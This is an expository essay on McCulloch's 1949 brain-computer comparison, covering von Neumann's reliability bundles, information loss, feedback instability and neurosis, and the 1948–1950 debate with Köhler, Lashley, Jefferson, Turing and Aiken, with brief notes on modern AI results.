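The brain must also tolerate errors in its construction. At Hixon, McCulloch cited Wiener's estimate that human chromosomes hold at most one volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, enough to specify the connections of ten thousand neurons. The genome actually holds about 6 billion bits. The neocortex has 150 trillion synapses, and naming the target of each would take about 34 bits. The total, 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, is nearly a million times what the genome holds. McCulloch was therefore right that genes can fix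 only a general plan. In his account, they specify a fairly simple machine, which builds a more complicated one, and so on up to the finished brain. Lashley told the same meeting that two animals that behave alike may differ by 50 percent in the number of neurons in the temporal lobe.

### Parallel paths and coincidence

An engineer can make a calculation more reliable by doing it several times. Von Neumann imagined three machines that each make one error in 10¹⁰ steps. Any one of them would make about 100 errors in a problem of 10¹² steps. If the three compare results after every step and continue with the majority's answer, they fail only when two of them err together:

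3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10¹² = 3 × 10⁻⁸, or about one chance in 33 million

The biologist Paul Weiss objected that a nervous system also copes with injuries that no designer could have foreseen. Von Neumann replied that a designer only needs to foresee the general kind of error. A circuit that works as long as every resistor stays within ten percent of its proper value will survive any disturbance that leaves them within that range, whatever its cause.

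McCulloch saw the same principle in the eye. About a hundred million light receptors feed a million ganglion cells, whose fibers make up the optic nerve, so there are about a hundred receptors for each ganglion cell. He supposed that a ganglion cell fires only when its receptors fire together, a requirement he called coincidence. At Hixon he had assumed that a receptor has an even chance of firing in any millisecond. The chance that two fire together by accident is then a quarter, and for a hundred it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

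This figure applies only if all hundred receptors must fire together, which would make the eye nearly blind. If each receptor responded to a real light nine times in ten, all hundred would respond together only about once in 38,000 times. A cell that needed 75 of the hundred would almost never miss the light, but accidental firing would set it off about once in 3.5 million trials. McCulloch wrote of a "statistically significant number" of receptors, which fits a threshold like this much better than it fits the figure he gave.

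His calculation also assumes that the receptors err independently, though he had mentioned that pressure on the eyeball makes many of them fire at once when there is no light. If some common disturbance does this in one millisecond out of a million, the outgoing cell will send a false signal about every 17 minutes, and adding more receptors will not help.

Weaker correlations also limit what redundancy can achieve. If N signals are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation r, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent signals:

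N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

In 1994 Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome measured an average correlation of about 0.12 between neighboring cells in a visual area of monkeys' brains. At that level, a hundred cells together are about as reliable as eight independent ones, and a million cells are hardly more reliable than a hundred. Later theorists showed that some kinds of correlation do much less harm, but a brain cannot become more reliable just by adding cells that share the same errors.

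The eye uses coincidence, but on a smaller scale than McCulloch supposed. In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people in the dark see a flash when roughly 5 to 14 rods, in a patch of about 500, each absorb a photon. Heat sometimes triggers a rod, so requiring several at once prevents false alarms. At the center of gaze, where sight is sharpest, each cone has at least one outgoing cell of its own, so there is no hundred-to-one convergence.

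### The price in information

McCulloch said at Hixon, "We pay for certainty with information." He measured the loss by what he called corruption, the ratio of the information entering a system to the information leaving it. Two eyes with a hundred million receptors each, every receptor making one yes-or-no decision per millisecond, take in 2 × 10⁸ bits a millisecond. He used speech as the output. A telephone device that sampled the voice once a millisecond and sent either one pulse or none kept it largely intelligible, so he thought two bits a millisecond was more than enough. The corruption from sight to speech is therefore 10⁸.

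McCulloch and Pitts checked the output by imagining an impossibly good pianist, who strikes independently with all ten fingers ten times a second, at any of ten strengths, with each hand spanning ten of a hundred keys. They got about two bits a millisecond, though these rules seem to give only about 0.8. McCulloch attributed part of the loss to the muscles. A nerve of a thousand fibers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but the muscle only adds up the fibers' pulls, so it has about a thousand levels of tension, or ten bits. That is a hundredfold loss, and the eye accounts for another factor of a hundred. The remaining factor of 10,000 must arise between the eye and the muscles.

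Both ends of his estimate are too high. Neighboring receptors mostly receive similar light, and they respond too slowly to produce a new bit every millisecond. His figure for speech, 2,000 bits a second, covers the whole sound wave, including the speaker's tone and accent. In 2019 Christophe Coupé, François Pellegrino and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits of linguistic information a second.

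In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024, published in *Neuron* in 2025), Zheng and Meister arrived at the same ratio as McCulloch. They put sensory input at about 10⁹ bits a second and human behavior at about 10. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. They took such rates from earlier studies rather than new experiments, as Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* explains. McCulloch's input and output rates are both about 200 times higher than theirs, so the two ratios agree by luck.

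The estimate of a low output rate depends on what counts as output. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, the estimate includes only what changes the result of a task, such as which key a person hits but not how hard they hit it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from tripping would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepted the argument for conscious tasks.

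Zheng and Meister call the ratio largely unexplained, whereas McCulloch believed that most of the lost information is given up in exchange for security. Some of it is, as the rods show. But a typist also ignores the room, the desk and the color of the paper because they are irrelevant to the text, and ignoring them does not make the typing more reliable in McCulloch's sense. Even the very wasteful scheme that von Neumann worked out next repeats each signal fewer than 30,000 times, which leaves a factor of several thousand unexplained.

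### Von Neumann's bundles

In his example of three machines, von Neumann had ignored the possibility that the device comparing their results might fail. He took up this problem in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) assumed that every relay, including those that do the checking, gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

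Unchecked errors of this kind destroy any loop memory. If a cell that keeps itself firing has a probability ε of error at each step, it retains only (1 − 2ε)ˢ of its original advantage over a coin toss after s steps. At an average of one error in 200 steps, less than one percent of that advantage is left after 500 steps, or a quarter of a second at half a millisecond per step.

Von Neumann's remedy begins with a relay that takes three copies of a signal and gives the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

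ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

When ε is below one-sixth, repeated voting brings the error down to a stable level slightly above ε. At one-sixth or more, errors build up until the output is no better than chance. A complete network built this way needs ε below 0.73 percent, and its size roughly triples with each step of the calculation. A calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ relays.

He therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires. If at least 93 percent of them carry a pulse, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7 percent do, it means no. Anything in between is a malfunction. Each computing stage adds errors, so the bundle then passes through a stage that shuffles the wires and lets small groups vote. With perfect relays that take votes of three, a bundle with 20 percent of its wires wrong would have about 10 percent wrong after one round and 3 percent after two. The design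 he analyzed in detail used relays with two inputs and works only if each errs less than 1.07 percent of the time. For relays that err once in 200 operations, he calculated these failure rates:

| Wires in a bundle | Chance of malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 to run for eight hours between errors. For the brain he assumed 10¹³ working parts, counting the endings on each cell, and one serious error in 10,000 years. This gave bundles of 28,000, or 23,000 after he allowed for the smaller number of independent parts. If the working parts were whole cells, ten billion of them in bundles of 23,000 would do the work of only about 430,000 perfect relays, roughly as many as in twenty-two ENIACs. He thought the scheme impractical for the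 technology of the day but not absurd for nerve cells.

Von Neumann called the assumption of independent, constant error rates unrealistic, and warned that a network with loops might store its errors and keep repeating them. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his own result because it needed better neurons than real brains have, and far too many of them. Von Neumann had asked McCulloch to work on the problem.

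McCulloch's group got much better results by giving each neuron more inputs. Leo Verbeek showed that if every neuron in a rank receives every wire in the bundle, ten neurons can be as reliable as 5,000 of von Neumann's. Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd then applied the error-correcting codes of communication theory to computation. Their nets need less duplication but many more connections, and each neuron takes part in many functions, so no one can say what a single neuron is for.

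The group also studied errors that affect all neurons at once. In *The Stability of Biological Systems*, McCulloch recalls that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of all his neurons, and still think and walk. A net of three cells shows how this is possible. P fires if A or B fires, Q fires only if both do, and R fires by itself unless P or Q inhibits it. R therefore fires only when neither A nor B does. If every threshold drops by one, P fires all the time, Q fires if either A or B does, and it takes two inhibitory pulses to silence R. Each cell now responds differently to its inputs, but R still fires only when neither A nor B does.

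### Three kinds of breakdown

Redundancy also makes faults hard to find. McCulloch says that a brain, like ENIAC, may keep giving correct answers while parts of it fail, and that other parts take over the work of a damaged one. Doctors sometimes discover only after death that a person never had a corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain. People with Parkinson's disease have often lost about half of the dopamine-producing cells in part of the midbrain before they notice any symptoms.

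McCulloch explains mental illness to the engineers as three kinds of machine failure. In organic psychoses, poison, infection, lack of blood or a bullet has destroyed cells, and pathologists can see the damage after death. In functional psychoses, the relays are intact but have the wrong voltage, because they lack sugar or oxygen or a chemical reaction is blocked. He counts depression, mania, delirium, stupor and coma among these. In neuroses, the parts and the power supply are sound, but a feedback loop has become unstable.

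The voltage theory fits some of these conditions. A person whose blood sugar falls too low can become delirious or fall into a coma, and often recovers within minutes of receiving glucose. But researchers have found no general failure of the cells' batteries in depression or mania. McCulloch also says that the fit induced by electric shock treatment temporarily exhausts the batteries, but he doesn't explain why this should help a brain that already has the wrong voltage. The treatment does have evidence behind it, however. In 2003 the UK ECT Review Group pooled the controlled trials and found that it relieved depression more than a sham procedure did. Psychiatrists still use it for severe depression, now under anesthesia, although it can erase memories and no one is sure how it works.

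### Unstable feedback in brains and machines

A negative feedback loop measures a departure from some state and pushes the system back. Because the correction takes time, it can arrive when the system is already swinging the other way. At the frequency where this delay is half a cycle, the correction adds to the swing. If the loop's gain at that frequency is 0.8, each trip round the loop leaves 80 percent of the swing, and about 11 percent remains after ten trips. With a gain of 1.2, the swing grows sixfold in ten trips, until something in the loop reaches its limit. McCulloch is right that a corrective loop can turn regenerative when its gain rises, but Harry Nyquist of Bell Laboratories had shown in 1932 that a gain above one is not enough, because the timing also matters. A good amplifier can have a gain of thousands at frequencies where its correction arrives in time.

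Such oscillations occur in the nervous system. After a spinal cord injury, a sudden stretch of the calf can make the foot beat five to eight times a second. The usual explanation is that the stretch reflex, one of McCulloch's examples of negative feedback, has too much gain for its delay.

McCulloch goes much further when he writes that "all evidence now indicates" that neuroses begin in the same way. In his account, stress raises the gain of some loop, which then runs day and night for months or years. The loop draws in more and more cells, making them unavailable for other work, and tired cells around it block other signals. Repetition eventually leaves a trace, so the pattern returns even after an interruption. His only authority is Kubie, who had described a repetitive core in every neurosis, and no one had recorded such a loop in a patient.

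Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder gives the idea some support. Brain scans of people with the disorder often show too much activity in a circuit linking the frontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus. In 2013 Susanne Ahmari, René Hen and colleagues stimulated part of this circuit in mice for a few minutes a day. Within days the mice were grooming themselves excessively, and they continued for up to two weeks after the stimulation stopped. This resembles the lasting trace that McCulloch described, but it does not show that the trouble starts with a negative feedback loop whose gain is too high. Psychiatrists have also stopped treating neurosis as a single illness, and the American diagnostic manual dropped it as a category in 1980.

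For obsessions and compulsions that had taken hold, McCulloch thought a surgeon might have to cut the feedback loops of the frontal lobe. He admitted that patients lost "many of the highest traits of character" and the ability to form new categories. Egas Moniz received a Nobel Prize for this operation, the lobotomy, later in 1949. American surgeons performed tens of thousands of lobotomies, which left many patients apathetic and killed some. They largely abandoned the operation after antipsychotic drugs arrived in the 1950s. McCulloch later preferred implanted electrodes to "the cigar-clippers" in *Where Is Fancy Bred?*. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed doctors to use such electrodes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. A few hospitals still make small cuts in frontal pathways when all other treatments have failed.

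McCulloch also warned the engineers that the more negative feedback they built into machines, "the more surely they will have neuroses", and advised them to start on a "dimensional analysis of gremlins". Large machines do develop unstable oscillations. On August 10, 1996, generators across western North America began to swing against one another about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the power grid broke apart, and about 7.5 million customers lost electricity. Fast voltage regulators, which are negative feedback loops, can make such swings worse. Engineers counter the swings by adding stabilizers, which are further feedback loops that sense the swing and oppose it.

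## The article in the argument over whether computers could think

McCulloch's joke about neurotic machines was partly serious. In the last lines of the article, he calls such faults "demons with ideas and purposes of their own", and his definitions of ideas and purposes apply to machines. In his sense, a machine has an idea if it can recognize a shape at any size, and a system's purpose is the state to which a negative feedback loop returns it. He also defined the will, and this definition bears most directly on whether machines could think.

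### A machine with a will of its own

The definition rests on a difference between past and future. If every relay fires only when its proper inputs have fired, a signal in the brain implies an earlier signal nearer the sense organs, and so on back to an event in the world. A command from the brain does not imply a later movement in the same way, because it goes to lower circuits that keep the body upright, and these also receive signals from the muscles and the world. "We intend, they act," McCulloch told the engineers. At the Hixon Symposium he added that other signals may reach the motor cells before the command does.

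McCulloch thinks the notion of the will comes from people's discovery that they do not always do what they meant to do. By the same reasoning, he says that a machine that can detect when its output differs from the result it worked out "may be said to have a will of its own". He expects newer machines to erase mistakes in their output, and jokes that they might therefore prefer magnetic tape to punched cards.

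The definition rightly separates intention from movement, since a person can intend to lift an arm and fail. But by this standard any computer that writes a file, reads it back and compares the two has a will. Some machines of the day already came close. They performed every operation twice and returned to the last checked point if the results differed, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950).

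The definition also excludes people who clearly intend things. Some stroke patients insist that they have just moved a paralyzed arm. In 2008 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed such patients a realistic rubber hand in place of their own. When the hand stayed still, the patients were more likely to miss this if they had meant to move it themselves than if they had expected someone else to move it. McCulloch's test requires people to notice the gap between what they intended and what happened, but these patients' intention seems to have hidden it from them.

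McCulloch had distinguished people from machines more firmly in his Hixon talk, nine months before the article appeared. He opened the talk by warning that a new revolution "threatens us, the thinkers, with technological unemployment", because it would replace brains as the industrial revolution had replaced muscles. Yet he ended by denying machines the joy of creating new ideals: "robots have it not". He came closest to giving a reason when he said that the cortex can form many new connections as experience demands, whereas the designer of a computer had to specify which relays connect to which. That was true of the computers of 1948, but it concerns learning rather than joy, and engineers might one day build machines that form connections too.

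### Köhler's objections and McCulloch's reply

Köhler complained at the Hixon Symposium that McCulloch kept replacing hard psychological questions with easier ones while using the same words. His best example was having a goal. Feedback explains how someone who already has a goal steers toward it, but people often have goals they have no idea how to reach. Someone who wants to cure a disease, for instance, may have no method to follow and no measure of the distance left, so a feedback loop has no error to reduce. Köhler thought that having a goal is a relation between the self and an object, which depends on how the person perceives the object and on the person's state at the time, and McCulloch had not explained that relation.

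The same objection applies to the machine with a will. Detecting a discrepancy explains how a machine identifies wrong output, but not what makes the calculated number something the machine intends rather than just a number it contains.

Köhler found a similar substitution in McCulloch's account of value. Kay's *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind* (2001) describes a net that McCulloch designed in 1945, which chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single scale can rank the three, and McCulloch concluded that values are not amounts of one thing. Köhler replied that this theory explains which value wins a conflict. The same question arises for any two things that conflict, and answering it doesn't explain what it is for something to have value.

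Köhler also extended his complaint about isolated impulses, arguing that a real brain contains no expert on the wiring to tell its owner what each impulse means. If a person thinks that one thing is larger than another, he argued, that relation must be present in the brain process itself. A defender of McCulloch could answer that the wiring supplies the relation, since a cell that fires only after A and B have both fired is connected to both. But this answer assigns the proposition to the net rather than to any single impulse, so it concedes Köhler's point about impulses.

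Köhler went too far in his last argument when he concluded that the brain process for a square must itself have a square's features. McCulloch had once said that the brain's counterpart of a square might be a four-spoked shape. Köhler objected that people can show by their actions that a square has four straight sides, equal angles and parallel pairs of sides. If the brain process lacked these features, he argued, a separate mental square would have to guide the person's actions, which is dualism. But a computer can store a square as four pairs of numbers, none of which is straight or parallel to anything, and still guide a pen along four equal sides.

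Lashley sympathized with the attempt to explain behavior through nerve cells, but he said that the behavior McCulloch explained "never occurs in the intact organism". People recognize an object from a series of partial glimpses, for example, and McCulloch would need new assumptions about wiring to explain this. McCulloch placed part of his machinery for recognizing shapes in the areas next to the primary visual cortex, but Lashley had removed these areas from monkeys and found no disturbance of vision. "Experimentally they are not there," he said of the mechanisms. In the 1960s, however, Mortimer Mishkin showed that monkeys need the route through these areas to the temporal lobe to tell objects apart by sight.

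McCulloch replied the next day in one long statement instead of answering question by question. He wanted a theory that could account for a physicist, meaning a theory that showed whether such a complex machine can state how it works. If it can, he said, people can build others that do the same. He excluded consciousness, a word he would use only as a doctor does, for a patient who can bear witness to what the doctor also observes. He granted that the brain has electric fields but thought they blur its signals without carrying information, as would happen if engineers had to keep their electronics in tubs of salt water. He also suggested that one part of the cortex can take over a task from another, which might explain Lashley's results with monkeys but makes the theory harder to test.

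McCulloch never explained how an impulse can be a proposition or what it is to have a goal. When he asked whether he had left out any crucial questions, the chairman called on Gerard for a summary. Gerard asked about "the urge for the machine to calculate", and McCulloch did not answer that either.

### The public argument

Wiener soon brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. His book *Cybernetics* appeared that fall, and on December 27, 1948, Time's *In Man's Image* reported his view that brains and calculators seemed more and more alike. It also described calculators that went mad when an impulse began to circulate and spread, and cures that resembled shock treatment and lobotomy. Anyone who had read the magazine was therefore already familiar with the idea of neurotic machines that McCulloch described.

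Wiener also predicted a second industrial revolution, which would devalue the brain as the first had devalued the arm. He was less worried about thinkers than McCulloch was, and thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the change. But he warned, in a remark quoted by The Saturday Evening Post, that people of average ability would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

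Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, attacked the comparison of brains with machines in his Lister Oration of June 9, 1949. He would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He said no machine could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse. McCulloch's machine with a will would fail this test, since it can detect an error without minding it. Turing, who worked on Manchester's new computer, told *The Times* that comparing sonnets was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

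At the Royal Society of Medicine in London that September, the psychiatrist Frederick Golla objected to McCulloch that living beings could "objectify themselves" and that nothing mechanical ever could. McCulloch replied that he had shown that machines have ideas and purposes, so it was no "great matter" to design one with knowledge of its own thinking (Husbands and Holland, 2012, *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*). This was much bolder than what he had said at Hixon, and it depends entirely on his definitions. A thermostat has a purpose in his sense, but that doesn't make it any easier to design one with knowledge of its own thinking.

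On September 13 McCulloch gave the opening talk to the Ratio Club, a dining club of mostly young British scientists interested in cybernetics. He chose "Finality and Form in Nervous Activity", a popular lecture from 1946, and the members' letters show that almost all of them were disappointed. The club's founder, John Bates, had heard him speak six times and complained of "chunks of his purple stuff stored parrot-wise".

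McCulloch then visited Turing in Manchester. No record of their conversation survives, but Turing later called him "a charlatan", according to Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography. Husbands and Holland suggest that Turing may have disliked the same style that put off the club. The insult doesn't show which of McCulloch's ideas, if any, Turing rejected. McCulloch thought much more highly of Turing, and had said in 1948 that he started from the wrong angle and got going properly only after he saw Turing's 1936 paper.

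In December 1949 McCulloch and the science writer John Pfeiffer published a popular version of the comparison, "Of Digital Computers Called Brains", in *The Scientific Monthly*. Powers (2020), in *The Cybernetic Origins of Life*, quotes passages that closely follow the engineers' article. In them, McCulloch and Pfeiffer write that machines able to compare what they intend with the record they make may have "wills of their own". They add that a computer with as many tubes as a brain has neurons would now need the Pentagon to house it. They also mention the gremlins again, as "diseases which defy dimensional analysis", though in June McCulloch had told the engineers to prepare such an analysis. The June article came six months earlier, although Powers calls the December one the first medical comparison of the brain with a digital computer.

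Time's *The Thinking Machine*, the cover story of January 23, 1950, reported that Wiener thought the brain resembled a computing machine, while McCulloch "goes further" and says that it "is actually a computer". According to Time, some practical computer builders deplored his analogies but agreed with him that the machines needed better memories. Unnamed "philosophical worriers" feared that computers would develop wills and desires. The young engineers at Harvard were more lighthearted, telling Time that they blamed a machine like a responsible person when it worked badly and called it a tool when it worked well.

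Their professor, Howard Aiken, led the opposition to Wiener's way of talking. He admitted to Time that computers had, at least in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thinking except imagination, which he could not define. Less than four weeks later The Saturday Evening Post quoted him as saying, "They can't think any more than a stone." These statements are hard to reconcile. Aiken had narrowed his concept of thinking, which Claude Shannon said in the same article was the only alternative to admitting the possibility of mechanized thinking.

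### Turing judges the performance

In October 1950 Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games like this with GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character. Interrogators took it for the person 73 percent of the time.

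McCulloch had argued that nerve cells are relays, that nets of relays can carry out any logical operation, and that people think with such nets, so a mechanism can think. This argument would be weakened if nerve cells turned out not to be relays. Turing's argument doesn't depend on how nerve cells work, because he judged a machine by what it does, whatever is inside it. He attached no theoretical importance to brains and computers both using electricity, since Charles Babbage's mechanical computer would have used none.

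Turing even denied McCulloch's premise. The nervous system, he wrote, is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error in the information about the size of an incoming impulse may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing one. One objection was that a digital computer therefore could not imitate it. Turing answered with the example of a differential analyzer, a continuous machine that gives slightly inexact results. If an interrogator asks for the value of pi, a digital computer can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart, because the digital computer only has to match the spread of the analyzer's answers, not its internal workings.

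In 1952 McCulloch and the physicist Donald MacKay compared two ways a synapse could carry information. They found that using the intervals between pulses could be more efficient than a binary code of pulse or no pulse, as Husbands and Holland explain. This result helped to weaken McCulloch's own premise, but it makes no difference to Turing's argument.

McCulloch's and Turing's views were fairly close. McCulloch said at the Hixon Symposium that people could build logical machines out of almost any material, and that the same tasks would require the same design principles. Turing, in a 1948 report that Powers quotes, called an infant's cortex an unorganized machine that training could organize. They differed mainly in what they wanted to know. According to Kay, McCulloch cared much more about how a mechanism can produce thought than about building thinking machines.

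Turing also answered Jefferson. He wrote that if good performance is not enough, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He suggested questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student, to find out whether it understood what it had written. This is a fair reply to someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't explain feeling or what it is to have a goal. Turing acknowledged that there was some mystery about consciousness.

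### Documented links and shared ideas

Much of this debate is about the same questions as the June 1949 article, but few of the other works have a documented connection to it.

| Work | Connection with the June 1949 article |
|---|---|
| Wiener's *Cybernetics*, 1948 | McCulloch lists it among his references |
| Jefferson's oration, June 1949 | Same month and subject, too close in time for either to answer the other |
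| Ratio Club talk, September 1949 | McCulloch's references include the 1946 lecture on which he based it |
| McCulloch and Pfeiffer, December 1949 | Same main author, with several of the same arguments and jokes |
| Time, January 1950 | Describes McCulloch's view but does not name the article |
| The Saturday Evening Post, February 1950 | Does not mention McCulloch |
| Turing's paper, October 1950 | Shared ideas only; Turing cites Jefferson but not McCulloch |

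Powers writes that the popular article cites Turing's 1950 paper, but Turing's paper appeared ten months after the article. Turing may instead have drawn on McCulloch for his estimate of the brain's storage. He put it at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits, a range that includes McCulloch's 10¹³, and thought that most of it probably held visual impressions, much like McCulloch's snapshots. But he named no source, and his range is wide enough to include most guesses.

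Most of the influence on computing that historians can document came from the 1943 paper. Von Neumann used its idealized neurons in his 1945 design for the EDVAC computer, and Kay writes that the paper's closed loops became the model for the machine's memory. There is no comparable evidence that the June 1949 article changed how anyone built or judged a machine.

### Aiken and the mathematicians

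Aiken also told The Saturday Evening Post, "There is no substitute for the mathematician, and there never will be." He had a practical reason to think so, since Harvard's Mark II could not have worked out which calculations to do. When the Air Force asked how fast a bomber should fly to get the most miles per gallon, his assistant Peter Young spent two days organizing 100 items of data and translating them into punched tape. The machine then produced 7,920 results in 36 hours, which would have taken Young a month of work around the clock by hand.

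That division of labor no longer holds. In July 2025 AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They worked from the same written problems as the human contestants, so nobody had to plan the calculations for them. By 2026 AI systems were also proving theorems that had been open questions. Finding a proof is part of the work that Aiken thought would never have a substitute.

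These results bear directly on Turing's question, because anyone with the right training can check a proof without knowing what produced it. They are much weaker evidence about McCulloch's account of the brain. The artificial neural networks in today's AI systems descend from McCulloch-Pitts nets, but their units pass on finely graded numbers instead of all-or-none pulses, and they learn through many small changes to their connection strengths. Their success supports McCulloch's conclusion that a mechanism can do this kind of intellectual work, but not his premise that the brain is a digital machine, since two very different mechanisms can arrive at the same proof.
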